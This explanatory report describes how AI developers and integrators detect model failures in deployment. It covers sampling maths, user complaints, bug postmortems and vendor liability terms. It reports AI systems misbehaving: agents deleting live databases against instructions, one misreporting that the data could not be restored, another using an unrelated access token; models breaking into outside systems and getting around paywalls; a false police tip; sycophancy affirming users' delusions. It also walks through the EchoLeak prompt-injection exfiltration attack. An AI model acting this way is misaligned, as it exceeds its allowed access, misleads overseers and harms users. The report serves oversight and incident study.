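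In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but didn't make clear whether it should clear a few cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user later reported that all the data had gone. A grader looking only at the code would have struggled to see the problem, because it depended on what the user had meant. In another case, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where it was centred. ChatGPT described a different earthquake and stuck to its answer when the user objected.

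Models were about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, in conversations where the user's mood worsened. Worsening mood therefore helps narrow the search for failures, but it isn't enough to identify them. As a hypothetical example, if models broke the rules in 1% of other conversations, they would break them in about 2% of the selected ones, and the remaining 98% of users would be upset about something else. A model still has to read each selected conversation to work out what went wrong. In Sheahan's tests, newer models were better at this, with GPT-5 ahead of two older OpenAI models.

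The method misses users who are happy with a bad answer, such as the shopper with the lamp, who gets angry only after the conversation ends, or a person whose delusion the chatbot keeps confirming.

Many business uses produce no record of users' moods. When a program sends 10,000 invoices to a model for sorting, no user is in the conversation to complain about mistakes. Users of a support assistant on a shop's website do complain in the chat, as ChatGPT's users do. The integrator that runs the assistant could use a capable model to run the same search on its own logs and, unlike OpenAI, could check the disputed answers against the shop's rules.

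### What a developer can see in API traffic

A developer can learn quite a lot from business traffic, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) showed. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API and had Claude estimate how risky each was and how independently the agent was working. Software engineering made up almost half of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

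Claude could read the system prompt and the conversation up to each call, so Anthropic could see what had led to an action. But Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests into one session to follow what the agent did next. It also could not see the customer's other software, so it could not tell, for example, whether the cryptocurrency trades that some agents ordered took place. Anthropic suspected that many apparent data thefts were security tests. An agent that seemed to work without supervision might also have had a person checking its output later.

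Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. It measured how long Claude worked before stopping and examined 500,000 user interruptions. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Each such interruption is a possible sign of a failure that the user may never have reported. Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people.

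Anthropic could see more because it had written the software around the model. The difference is not simply between consumers and businesses, since programmers use Claude Code at work as well as at home. If a rival firm builds a coding tool on Anthropic's API, Anthropic may receive almost the same requests but be unable to put them back together.

Reviewers who can't link requests can still catch a wrong refund answer, because it shows in a single request. But they may miss an agent that borrows a password and deletes a table three hours later, because each request can look fine on its own.

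The tools that protect privacy also hide some failures. Anthropic studies large numbers of conversations with a system called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Claude reads a sample and answers fixed questions about each conversation, such as what the user was working on. The system then groups similar answers and describes each group. Researchers see the descriptions and counts but never the conversations. The system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.

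The agent study had a similar rule and left out tasks that only a few customers were doing. The rule makes sense for privacy, because a group with one customer could reveal that customer's business. But an integrator with 50,000 end users may count as one customer. If its product fails in an unusual way, the rule could remove the failure from the results, however many people it affects. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future Insights studies, after outside experts linked one group to a particular open-source project.

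Insights can also report problems that do not exist. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and does not allow an answer such as "nothing", Claude will find something every time, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The system's instructions also slightly favour descriptions of harmful behaviour. Anyone who receives a table of failures from such a system should first check how the question was worded. If the table lists a fault for every conversation, that suggests the question did not allow "nothing" as an answer.

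The appendix describes a programme in which Anthropic let outside researchers use Insights. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The conversations came from Free, Pro and Max plans, with none from Team, Enterprise or API customers. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading results on Claude conversations, and nobody could read those conversations to find out why.

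Even so, one of the programme's findings weakens the case against consumer records. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over work that affects others or is hard to undo. This was most common when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money. A developer that searches only its consumer records will therefore find many mistakes in such work, but it is less likely to see mistakes that depend on a company's internal systems or an integrator's instructions.

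### How many conversations it takes

The number of readable conversations puts a limit on how rare a failure can be before a search misses it. Suppose a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, and the developer examines *n* of them, chosen at random. The chance that any one conversation is free of the failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them are is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

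1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| How often the failure occurs | 50,000 conversations | 1 million | 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 22% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.5% | 10% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, if a failure occurs once in every N conversations, it takes 3N conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI does not expect Deployment Simulation to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For each of three of the releases it studied, it had about 200,000 conversations, which gives a 63% chance of seeing a failure that rare. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a search of one million would probably miss. It still relies on deliberate attacks and targeted tests to find such failures.

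The formula is optimistic because one example may not be enough for anyone to recognise a new kind of failure. When planning their audit of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would reliably detect a new kind of failure only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, the lowest failure rate they could reliably detect was therefore about 1 in 35,000. If a failure occurs once in 200,000 conversations, a million conversations have a 99% chance of including at least one example but only about a 3% chance of including ten or more.

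Graders also make mistakes. If a grader misses half of the real cases, the failure is in effect half as common, and the 22% in the table falls to 12%. False alarms may be the bigger problem. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a million conversations, along with perhaps five real cases, and a person or another model would have to review all the flagged conversations.

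The calculation above holds only if the failure is equally common everywhere, and many failures are not, so the developer with the largest consumer app does not always have the advantage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one consumer conversation in 1,000 is about returning goods, and that the model drops an exception in one out of 2,000 of those. The failure then occurs once in two million consumer conversations, and a developer that reads a million of them has a 39% chance of seeing it. If the shop's support assistant deals only with returns, its 50,000 conversations should contain about 25 cases. The integrator is therefore almost certain to have the failure in its records, even though it has one twentieth as many as the developer.

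Before switching to a new version of a model, a business could, for example, save 5,000 real requests, mark the correct answers, and run the requests through the new version. This would give it a 99% chance of catching an error that affects one request in 1,000. If the assistant can pay out money, the test has to use a copy of the payment system.

Using the same requests each time also avoids a problem with live monitoring, where a rise in errors after an update does not prove that the update caused it. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many behaviours varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt or in what users were asking may have caused some of that variation.

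The saved test can also go wrong, most simply when the shop changes its returns policy and nobody updates the marked answers. This usually shows up as a sudden batch of errors that all involve the same rule. It is harder to notice when the saved requests become less like current ones, because the model keeps passing the test while complaints rise.

### Records that nobody read in time

A developer can hold a complete record of a failure for months without knowing about it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out.

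The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic was unlikely to receive a complaint, so its own search was the only realistic way to discover the failure.

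None of the usual obstacles was present, since no customer had asked for zero data retention and no integrator was involved. Two days after it told the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this kind of failure and several others, such as getting around restrictions to reach data that requires a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects. The dates don't show how much of the 81 days Anthropic spent finding the tip and how much it spent deciding what to do about it, and a developer would need to shorten both.

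A search can also miss relevant records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but a set-up mistake had allowed it. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, and the agent missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company came across these in August, while collecting material for METR to review, and found a fourth incident, from January.

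Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Ordinary software first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the software selected. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The result is reassuring about models breaking into outside systems, which Anthropic was looking for, but the filter would miss failures that don't involve internet access, such as a model deleting the wrong local file.

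A developer that says it monitors its records should be able to say what share of them it searched last month, what it searched for, and how long the last serious failure it found had been in the records. A business that keeps its own logs can also test its monitoring by planting a few realistic failures, such as a refund that breaks the rules, telling only one person where they are, and counting the days until somebody else reports them.

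## Reports from users, business customers and outside testers

Searching usage records finds failures that nobody complained about, but it can miss failures that are obvious to users. In 2025 and again in 2026, Anthropic's models gave worse answers for weeks while the company's own tests failed to show it, and user complaints helped its engineers find the causes. Complaints and ratings can also mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, partly because the people who had tried it liked it.

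### Who reports failures

Consumers are the largest group. In April 2026 OpenAI had 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and 9 million paying business customers (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Most consumers probably never report anything, and those who do often give only a thumbs-down, which doesn't explain what was wrong.

Unhappy users also post on forums. In spring 2026 they traded anecdotes, prompts and side-by-side answers on X, GitHub and Reddit to work out why Claude seemed worse, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). InfoQ (2026) quoted a detailed post in which a user blamed five faults in Claude Code on particular instructions in its system prompt and on how Anthropic had trained the model.

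People who post on forums tend to be programmers and heavy users, and they influence one another. Once a rumour spreads that a company has quietly weakened its model to save money, an ordinary bad answer looks like proof. Axios mentioned habituation, in which people get used to a model that once amazed them and start to notice its flaws. This would produce complaints of a decline even if the model had not changed.

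Business customers are fewer than individual users, but those that measure their results can report an error rate instead of an impression, and they usually have a support contact to send it to. But they mostly look for failures that cost them money, so a shop has little reason to investigate an assistant that wrongly refuses refunds.

Researchers, journalists and security testers are the smallest group. Their reports are usually the most detailed, because few people will publish or pay for a finding that others can't reproduce. They also choose what to test. Journalists look for striking answers and security testers look for flaws that earn a reward, so a model that gets one customs code in 300 wrong is unlikely to interest either.

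### Three bugs in the summer of 2025

In early August 2025 some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the systems that run its models.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

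The second bug, a wrong setting on some servers, was easier to see. From 25 August, the models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer or made obvious errors in code.

The third bug affected how the model picked each token (a word or part of a word). A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks from the most likely. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find these tokens, and on some chips this method could discard the top one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault, but Anthropic removed the workaround in August because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. According to Anthropic, the same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were on.

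Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. The complaints were also confusing, because each bug had different symptoms. The routing bug affected users unevenly, because once the wrong server had answered someone, it was likely to answer their next messages too. Some people therefore got bad responses repeatedly, while others noticed nothing unusual. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

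A rough calculation shows why the early complaints didn't stand out. Suppose users normally send 200 complaints per million requests, half of all misrouted requests produce a noticeably bad answer, and one bad answer in 100 leads to a complaint. The complaint figures below are calculated from these invented assumptions and Anthropic's misrouting rates.

| Where and when | Sonnet 4 requests misrouted | Extra complaints per million requests |
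|---|---|---|
| Overall, from 5 August | 0.8% | 40 |
| Overall, worst hour on 31 August | 16% | 800 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 9 |
| Google's Vertex, 27 August to 16 September | Under 0.0004% | Under 0.02 |

Complaints could easily rise from 200 to 240 in a week by chance, but not to 1,000. On Bedrock, nine complaints on top of the usual 200 would have been too few to notice. If Anthropic had sold Claude only through the cloud companies, the bug would have done much less harm, but Anthropic would have been very unlikely to hear about it from users. Even when complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't find the cause right away, because nobody immediately connected the jump with that day's change in traffic.

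Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic's controls limit when engineers can open users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, according to a passage quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025). A user who pressed the thumbs-down button therefore registered a complaint and also gave engineers an example they could read.

User reports also helped with the third bug. Anthropic first noticed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It then found that complaints about an older model, Opus 3, matched the same bug, and reversed the change for that model on 12 September. It couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. A developer can sometimes fix a failure it can't reproduce, if a recent change is easy to undo.

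The second and third bugs did not affect the cloud platforms, but customers there had to wait for the routing fix. Anthropic began deploying it on 4 September and finished on its own platform and on Vertex by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September. Yet on 9 September Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page, gave 4 September as the end of the bug and described the incident as resolved. A Bedrock customer that relied on that entry might have blamed its own software for bad answers over the next nine days. Business customers should therefore ask when a fix was completed on the platform they use, and rerun their own tests after that date.

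### Claude Code in spring 2026

Half a year later, users complained about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes behind the decline.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Effect | Date reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | It lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | 7 April |
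| 26 March | It cleared old reasoning from sessions after an hour's idleness, but a bug repeated this on every later turn | Claude became forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools | 10 April |
| 16 April | It told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and normally at most 100 in a final answer | Scores on one test fell by 3% | 20 April |

The first change deliberately traded some intelligence for speed by lowering Claude's default effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent, and a notice in the program told users about the change. Many users cared more about intelligence than speed. They could switch back, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic added more notices.

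The second change contained a bug that got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

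The third change showed no sign of harm in several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it investigated the complaints, using a wider set of tests and removing lines of the system prompt one at a time.

Anthropic credited people who had used Claude Code's feedback command or had posted specific, reproducible examples online. It promised to have more of its staff use the public version, to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually. The first promise matters because employees who use a special version can't report faults that exist only in the public one.

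None of the three changes affected the API. The faults were in the software that Anthropic had written around the model, so a business that had built its own coding agent directly on the API would have had nothing to report. Other businesses could still have been affected, because many companies' engineers use Claude Code, and the changes also reached the Claude Agent SDK, a kit that other firms can use to build their own agents.

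The complaints took a long time to have an effect. Anthropic began looking into them in early March but found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. According to Nolan, the company implied in its early public statements that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. A developer that dismisses complaints may lose the users who send the best ones, since heavy users are the most likely both to notice a decline and to have tried a rival's product.

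### AMD's session logs

The best-documented complaint came from a business customer. In early April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, wrote in an analysis on GitHub that Claude Code was unusable for complex engineering. Her analysis covered more than 6,800 coding sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*.

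According to an analysis summarised in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), Claude went from reading several files before changing anything to editing almost immediately between late February and early March. It also made more mistakes and needed more supervision. Laurenzo's team also had a script that caught Claude giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking for permission it didn't need. The script caught nothing until early March, then caught such behaviour about ten times a day.

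Laurenzo linked the decline to an update that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, disputed this on Hacker News, writing that the update changed only what users saw. Transcripts stored on a user's computer no longer contained the reasoning, so anyone analysing them could wrongly conclude that Claude had not done it. Cherny confirmed two other changes. Since 9 February the model had set its own thinking time, and since early March the default effort level had been medium.

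Anthropic's later account supports Laurenzo's description of the symptoms more than Laurenzo's explanation of the cause. The lower effort setting did make Claude Code worse, and the bug that erased Claude's reasoning was probably still active when Cherny replied, though his reply didn't mention it. Neither problem explains a decline that began in February. Laurenzo's analysis also covered a single team, whose work may have changed over those weeks. But it gave Anthropic dates and countable changes in behaviour, which are useful even if the customer's theory about the cause is wrong.

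AMD's complaint depended on old records. A Hacker News commenter who claimed to have written the analysis said that Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after 20 days by default, and that people who hadn't changed this setting or made backups had only their memories. The commenter had kept logs from before the decline. Claude had analysed the logs, according to a passage of the report that another commenter quoted.

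Other business customers gave less detail. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. The figure is alarming, but an engineer at Anthropic could do little to investigate it without knowing the tasks and the dates.

Cherny's replies show what a developer needs from a complaint. When a user wrote that Claude was rushing to finish its work even at high effort, Cherny asked for the identifier that Claude Code's bug command produces, so that his team could tell a bug from ordinary variation, and another user posted five. A business customer reporting a failure should send such an identifier if its contract allows, along with the time, the platform, the model version, the settings, and an example of the same task from before the decline. If support staff keep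 asking for these details, the customer probably isn't logging them.

Business customers may also get better treatment. Cherny said that Anthropic would test high effort as the default for its Team and Enterprise subscriptions. At the time, people on the cheaper Pro plan couldn't change the setting in some of Anthropic's apps. Anthropic restored the higher default for everyone on 7 April.

### When users like the failure

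On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. User feedback had helped cause the failure.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

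An invented example shows how that can happen. A user wants to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on user approval, the total reward is

(1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × approval

With *w* = 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.74 and the flattering answer 0.66. With *w* = 0.5, the candid answer scores 0.65 and the flattering answer 0.75, so training now pushes the model towards flattery, even though neither answer has changed and no user has given a dishonest rating.

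Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But they were mostly worried about tone and style, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have supported their concerns. OpenAI released the version because the user data were good, despite the testers' vague unease.

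OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The numbers were also weaker evidence than they looked, because the trial measured users' approval and the training had just rewarded the model for winning it. A good result was to be expected whether or not the model had become more useful.

The public release revealed the failure quickly, but it also exposed a very large number of people to it. By Sunday 27 April, two days after everyone had the update, OpenAI could see from early use, feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began to restore the old version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

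Less obvious versions of the problem can last much longer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from Anthropic's consumer app for signs that Claude might distort people's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations submitted as feedback, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the risk was moderate or severe.

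In some of the worst conversations, Claude agreed with people over dozens of messages that family members or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Most users who acted on such beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. These people would not press a thumbs-down button, so a developer that trusted its ratings would conclude that the conversations had gone well. The study can't show how many people were harmed, because the researchers could see only single conversations.

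OpenAI promised several changes after the GPT-4o episode:

- Problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability can now block a release, even when ratings look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Expert testers' impressions count for more.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and explains their known limitations.

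OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. By 2026 its pre-release forecasts also covered delusions and emotional dependence.

Businesses that ask customers to rate a support chat face the same problem. The shopper with the lamp would probably have given five stars to the answer that promised a refund if asked before the shop refused to pay. An integrator can check whether conversations that led to a dispute had unusually high ratings. If they did, the assistant is probably promising too much.

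### Testing an enterprise deployment from outside

Outsiders can test only the systems they can access. A journalist can ask the assistant on a shop's website about sale items fifty times and publish the answers. A researcher with an API account can test the model on its own, outside any company's product. Neither can find out how a bank's internal agent behaves, because its instructions, documents and tools are inside the bank.

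Assistants that any company can buy are somewhere in between. In 2025 the security firm Aim Security reported a flaw it named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions for the model. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot might retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would send that information to the attacker when it loaded the image, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim Security published it, and said no customer had been affected.

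A tester can look for this sort of flaw with a Copilot subscription and some invented secrets, without access to a real company's data. To learn whether an attacker has already used the flaw against a real company, outsiders have to rely on Microsoft and its customers, who hold the records.

Microsoft is an integrator here, since Copilot runs on OpenAI's models. It could stop the leak without any change to the model. The model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document, which attackers exploit through "prompt injection", can also cause trouble in other companies' products.

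Outsiders also need somewhere to send what they find. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 companies that sell AI products handle reports of security flaws. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) had a policy that mentioned flaws specific to AI. Those policies differed a lot in what they accepted.

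| Type of flaw | How often policies accepted reports of it |
|---|---|
| Copying a model through its answers (model extraction) | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Getting past a model's safeguards (jailbreaking) | 27% |
| False statements (hallucination) | 17% |

Most of these policies would cover EchoLeak, but very few would cover the wrong refund answer. Companies have a fair reason for this, since anyone can collect a hundred false answers in an afternoon and a security team can't patch them one by one. But the policies concentrated on technical attacks, while most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues compared with them concerned unsafe or false content, so these channels are least likely to accept the kind of failure that the public meets most often.

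Companies that build applications on generative AI, many of them integrators, typically had policies that didn't mention AI. The researchers left out firms that only put a chatbot on their website, so the shop with the support assistant would not be among the 264 companies studied. Small shops are probably even less likely to have a policy.

A business can test its integrator's channel for reporting failures by submitting a harmless wrong answer without mentioning that it is a customer. If the integrator replies that false answers are out of scope and gives no other address, outsiders have nowhere to send reports of ordinary failures. A channel that accepts every report can also fail if trivial or invented ones keep staff so busy that others wait for weeks.

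Even a good report may get little response. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told several companies that invisible characters in text could disrupt their language models. Most of the model suppliers had not fixed the problem at the time. Piao and colleagues also cite proposals for a standard report format, legal protection for good-faith testers, and relays that pass reports along the supply chain. A relay could have warned the makers of other office assistants about EchoLeak while Microsoft was still fixing its own assistant.

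## What integrators pass on, and who is liable

Microsoft stopped EchoLeak on its own servers, without any change to OpenAI's model. Integrators handle most model failures similarly, because their customers want a quick fix and the integrator can't retrain the model. Telling the developer is extra work and can carry legal risks.

### How an integrator deals with a failure

In the case of the lamp bought in a sale, the integrator's engineer first has to work out which part of the product caused the wrong refund answer. The engineer reruns the shopper's question 20 times with the correct returns page, and the assistant still leaves out the exception 14 times, so an outdated page can't be the whole explanation. The system prompt tells the model to answer in under 40 words. Without that line, the model makes the mistake only six times. The instruction made the failure more common, but the model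 is also prone to it without the instruction. (These numbers are as invented as the lamp.)

The developer could use this result, a test case with its failure rate under two conditions. But the engineer's job is to stop the wrong refunds, and they can do that in several ways without the developer.

| Local fix | Effect in the shop's assistant | What the developer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line about sale items to the system prompt | The model usually gives the right answer | Nothing, unless someone reads the prompt |
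| Check each answer with a filter before the shopper sees it | The filter stops wrong answers that it recognises | Wrong answers that nobody seems to have rejected |
| Let ordinary software look up the refund rule | The model no longer decides | Fewer questions about refunds |
| Switch to another company's model | Depends on the new model | Lower sales, with no reason given |

An integrator's filter is particularly misleading for a developer that keeps records. The developer's records include the bad answer but not its rejection, which happened in the integrator's software.

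A local fix is usually better for the shop than waiting for the developer. The engineer can finish it in an afternoon, and software that looks up the rule will apply it consistently, while a retrained model might not.

Local fixes can cause trouble when the model is upgraded. A new model may take the instruction "sale items are for exchange only" more literally than the old one did and refuse refunds that the shop may legally owe for faulty goods. The integrator would see a new kind of complaint soon after the upgrade. To catch such problems earlier, it can add the requests that led to each fix to its saved tests and run them on every new model with and without the fix. If the new model passes without the fix, the engineer can delete the fix. If it fails, the integrator has a current test case to send to the developer with almost no extra work.

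Without such a routine, few integrators will find it worthwhile to report a weakness. Suppose 100 integrators run into the same one. Each can patch it for $1,000, while a report that lets the developer reproduce it, without private data, would cost $3,000 to prepare. Each integrator sensibly patches, because one that paid for a report would save its competitors money and gain little itself. Together they spend $100,000 on a problem that one early report might have solved.

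### Integrators that train their own models

An integrator often controls the records of a failure as well as the fix. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in the state, points out that when a lawyer's application runs on another company's model through an API, the application's provider, not the lawyer, decides how long the model supplier keeps data. A law firm that wants a failure investigated therefore has to ask the integrator first, even if the data came from the firm's own clients.

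Some integrators go further and use their records to train models of their own. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described in September 2025 how it does this for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns the model a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs it 0.25, and silence earns nothing. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

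0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Training therefore teaches the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor could release a new version and collect enough reactions for the next round of training in about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often.

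This fixes failures much faster than going through a separate developer would, but only Cursor's model improves. When a programmer uses Claude inside Cursor and throws away what it wrote, Anthropic may have the request and the answer, but it will know about the rejection only if a later request mentions it. Acceptance is also an imperfect signal, since a programmer can accept code whose bug appears a week later.

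An integrator with its own model also has a commercial reason not to report failures to its supplier, because the two now compete. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to use their services or outputs to train competing models, with some exceptions. An integrator that isn't sure whether its training data complies would be unwise to discuss in detail with the supplier how it collected thousands of corrections.

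### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds and runs applications. Replit built the agent largely on Anthropic's Claude models. On the ninth day the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he restored it with Replit's rollback function.

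Lemkin reported all this on X, where Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied within days. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. He said Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one, make backups easier to restore, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not alter anything.

These were good fixes because they changed what the agent could reach, and the first would have made the mistake nearly harmless. But the model had also disregarded an instruction and given a false account of the damage, and separating two databases did not address either problem. Replit had what a developer would need to study that behaviour, since the whole session had run on its platform. It is unclear whether Replit sent the session to Anthropic.

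A similar case followed in April 2026, when Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, wrote on X that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login failed. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data. Railway's chief executive recovered the data, and Railway changed its interface so that such deletions no longer take effect immediately.

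Four companies each held part of the evidence. PocketOS had the file with the token, Cursor had the session, Railway had the deletion command, and Anthropic had at most the requests to its model. Railway made the quickest repair, although it had no part in the agent's decision.

The two cases don't prove that one flaw survived from 2025 to 2026, because the models and products were different. Both accounts also come from customers who had reason to blame the tool. Both customers had an audience, and their public posts drew chief executives into the discussion. A dental practice that lost its appointment book in the same way would probably have filed a support ticket and received a refund, and Anthropic couldn't have learned about it from the news.

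### What the standard terms make each party pay for

The developers' standard terms put most of the cost of such a loss on the customer. Large customers often negotiate better terms, so the following are only the defaults. They come from Anthropic's terms as of November 2026, OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 (since replaced), and Google Cloud's terms as of April 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
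|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None; services and outputs come "as is" | The service will match its documentation, but answers may be wrong | No promise of error-free service |
| Outsiders' claims that the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims that the customer covers | Its inputs and data, and use that breaks the rules | Its applications and content, and use that breaks the agreement | Its applications and data, and use that breaks the rules |
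| General limit on what either side owes | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |

OpenAI's current agreement dates from 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that the agreement still excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. An automated summary on its site gives the same 12-month limit.

Suppose an integrator pays a developer $200,000 a year, and a model failure costs it $3 million in refunds to its own customers. To win a claim against the developer, the integrator would have to show that the developer had broken a promise, and the terms contain hardly any promises about the model's answers. Even if it won, the liability limit would normally leave it with less than 7% of its loss. The integrator therefore has little reason to spend money proving that the model was at fault, although it has a strong reason to prevent a second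 loss.

The limit doesn't apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other party. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, if someone harmed by an integrator's application sued OpenAI, the integrator would have to defend OpenAI and pay the damages, however large. Anthropic's wording is narrower because it doesn't mention applications. But it covers claims related to inputs, and a dispute over a chatbot's answer could well relate to the question a user typed.

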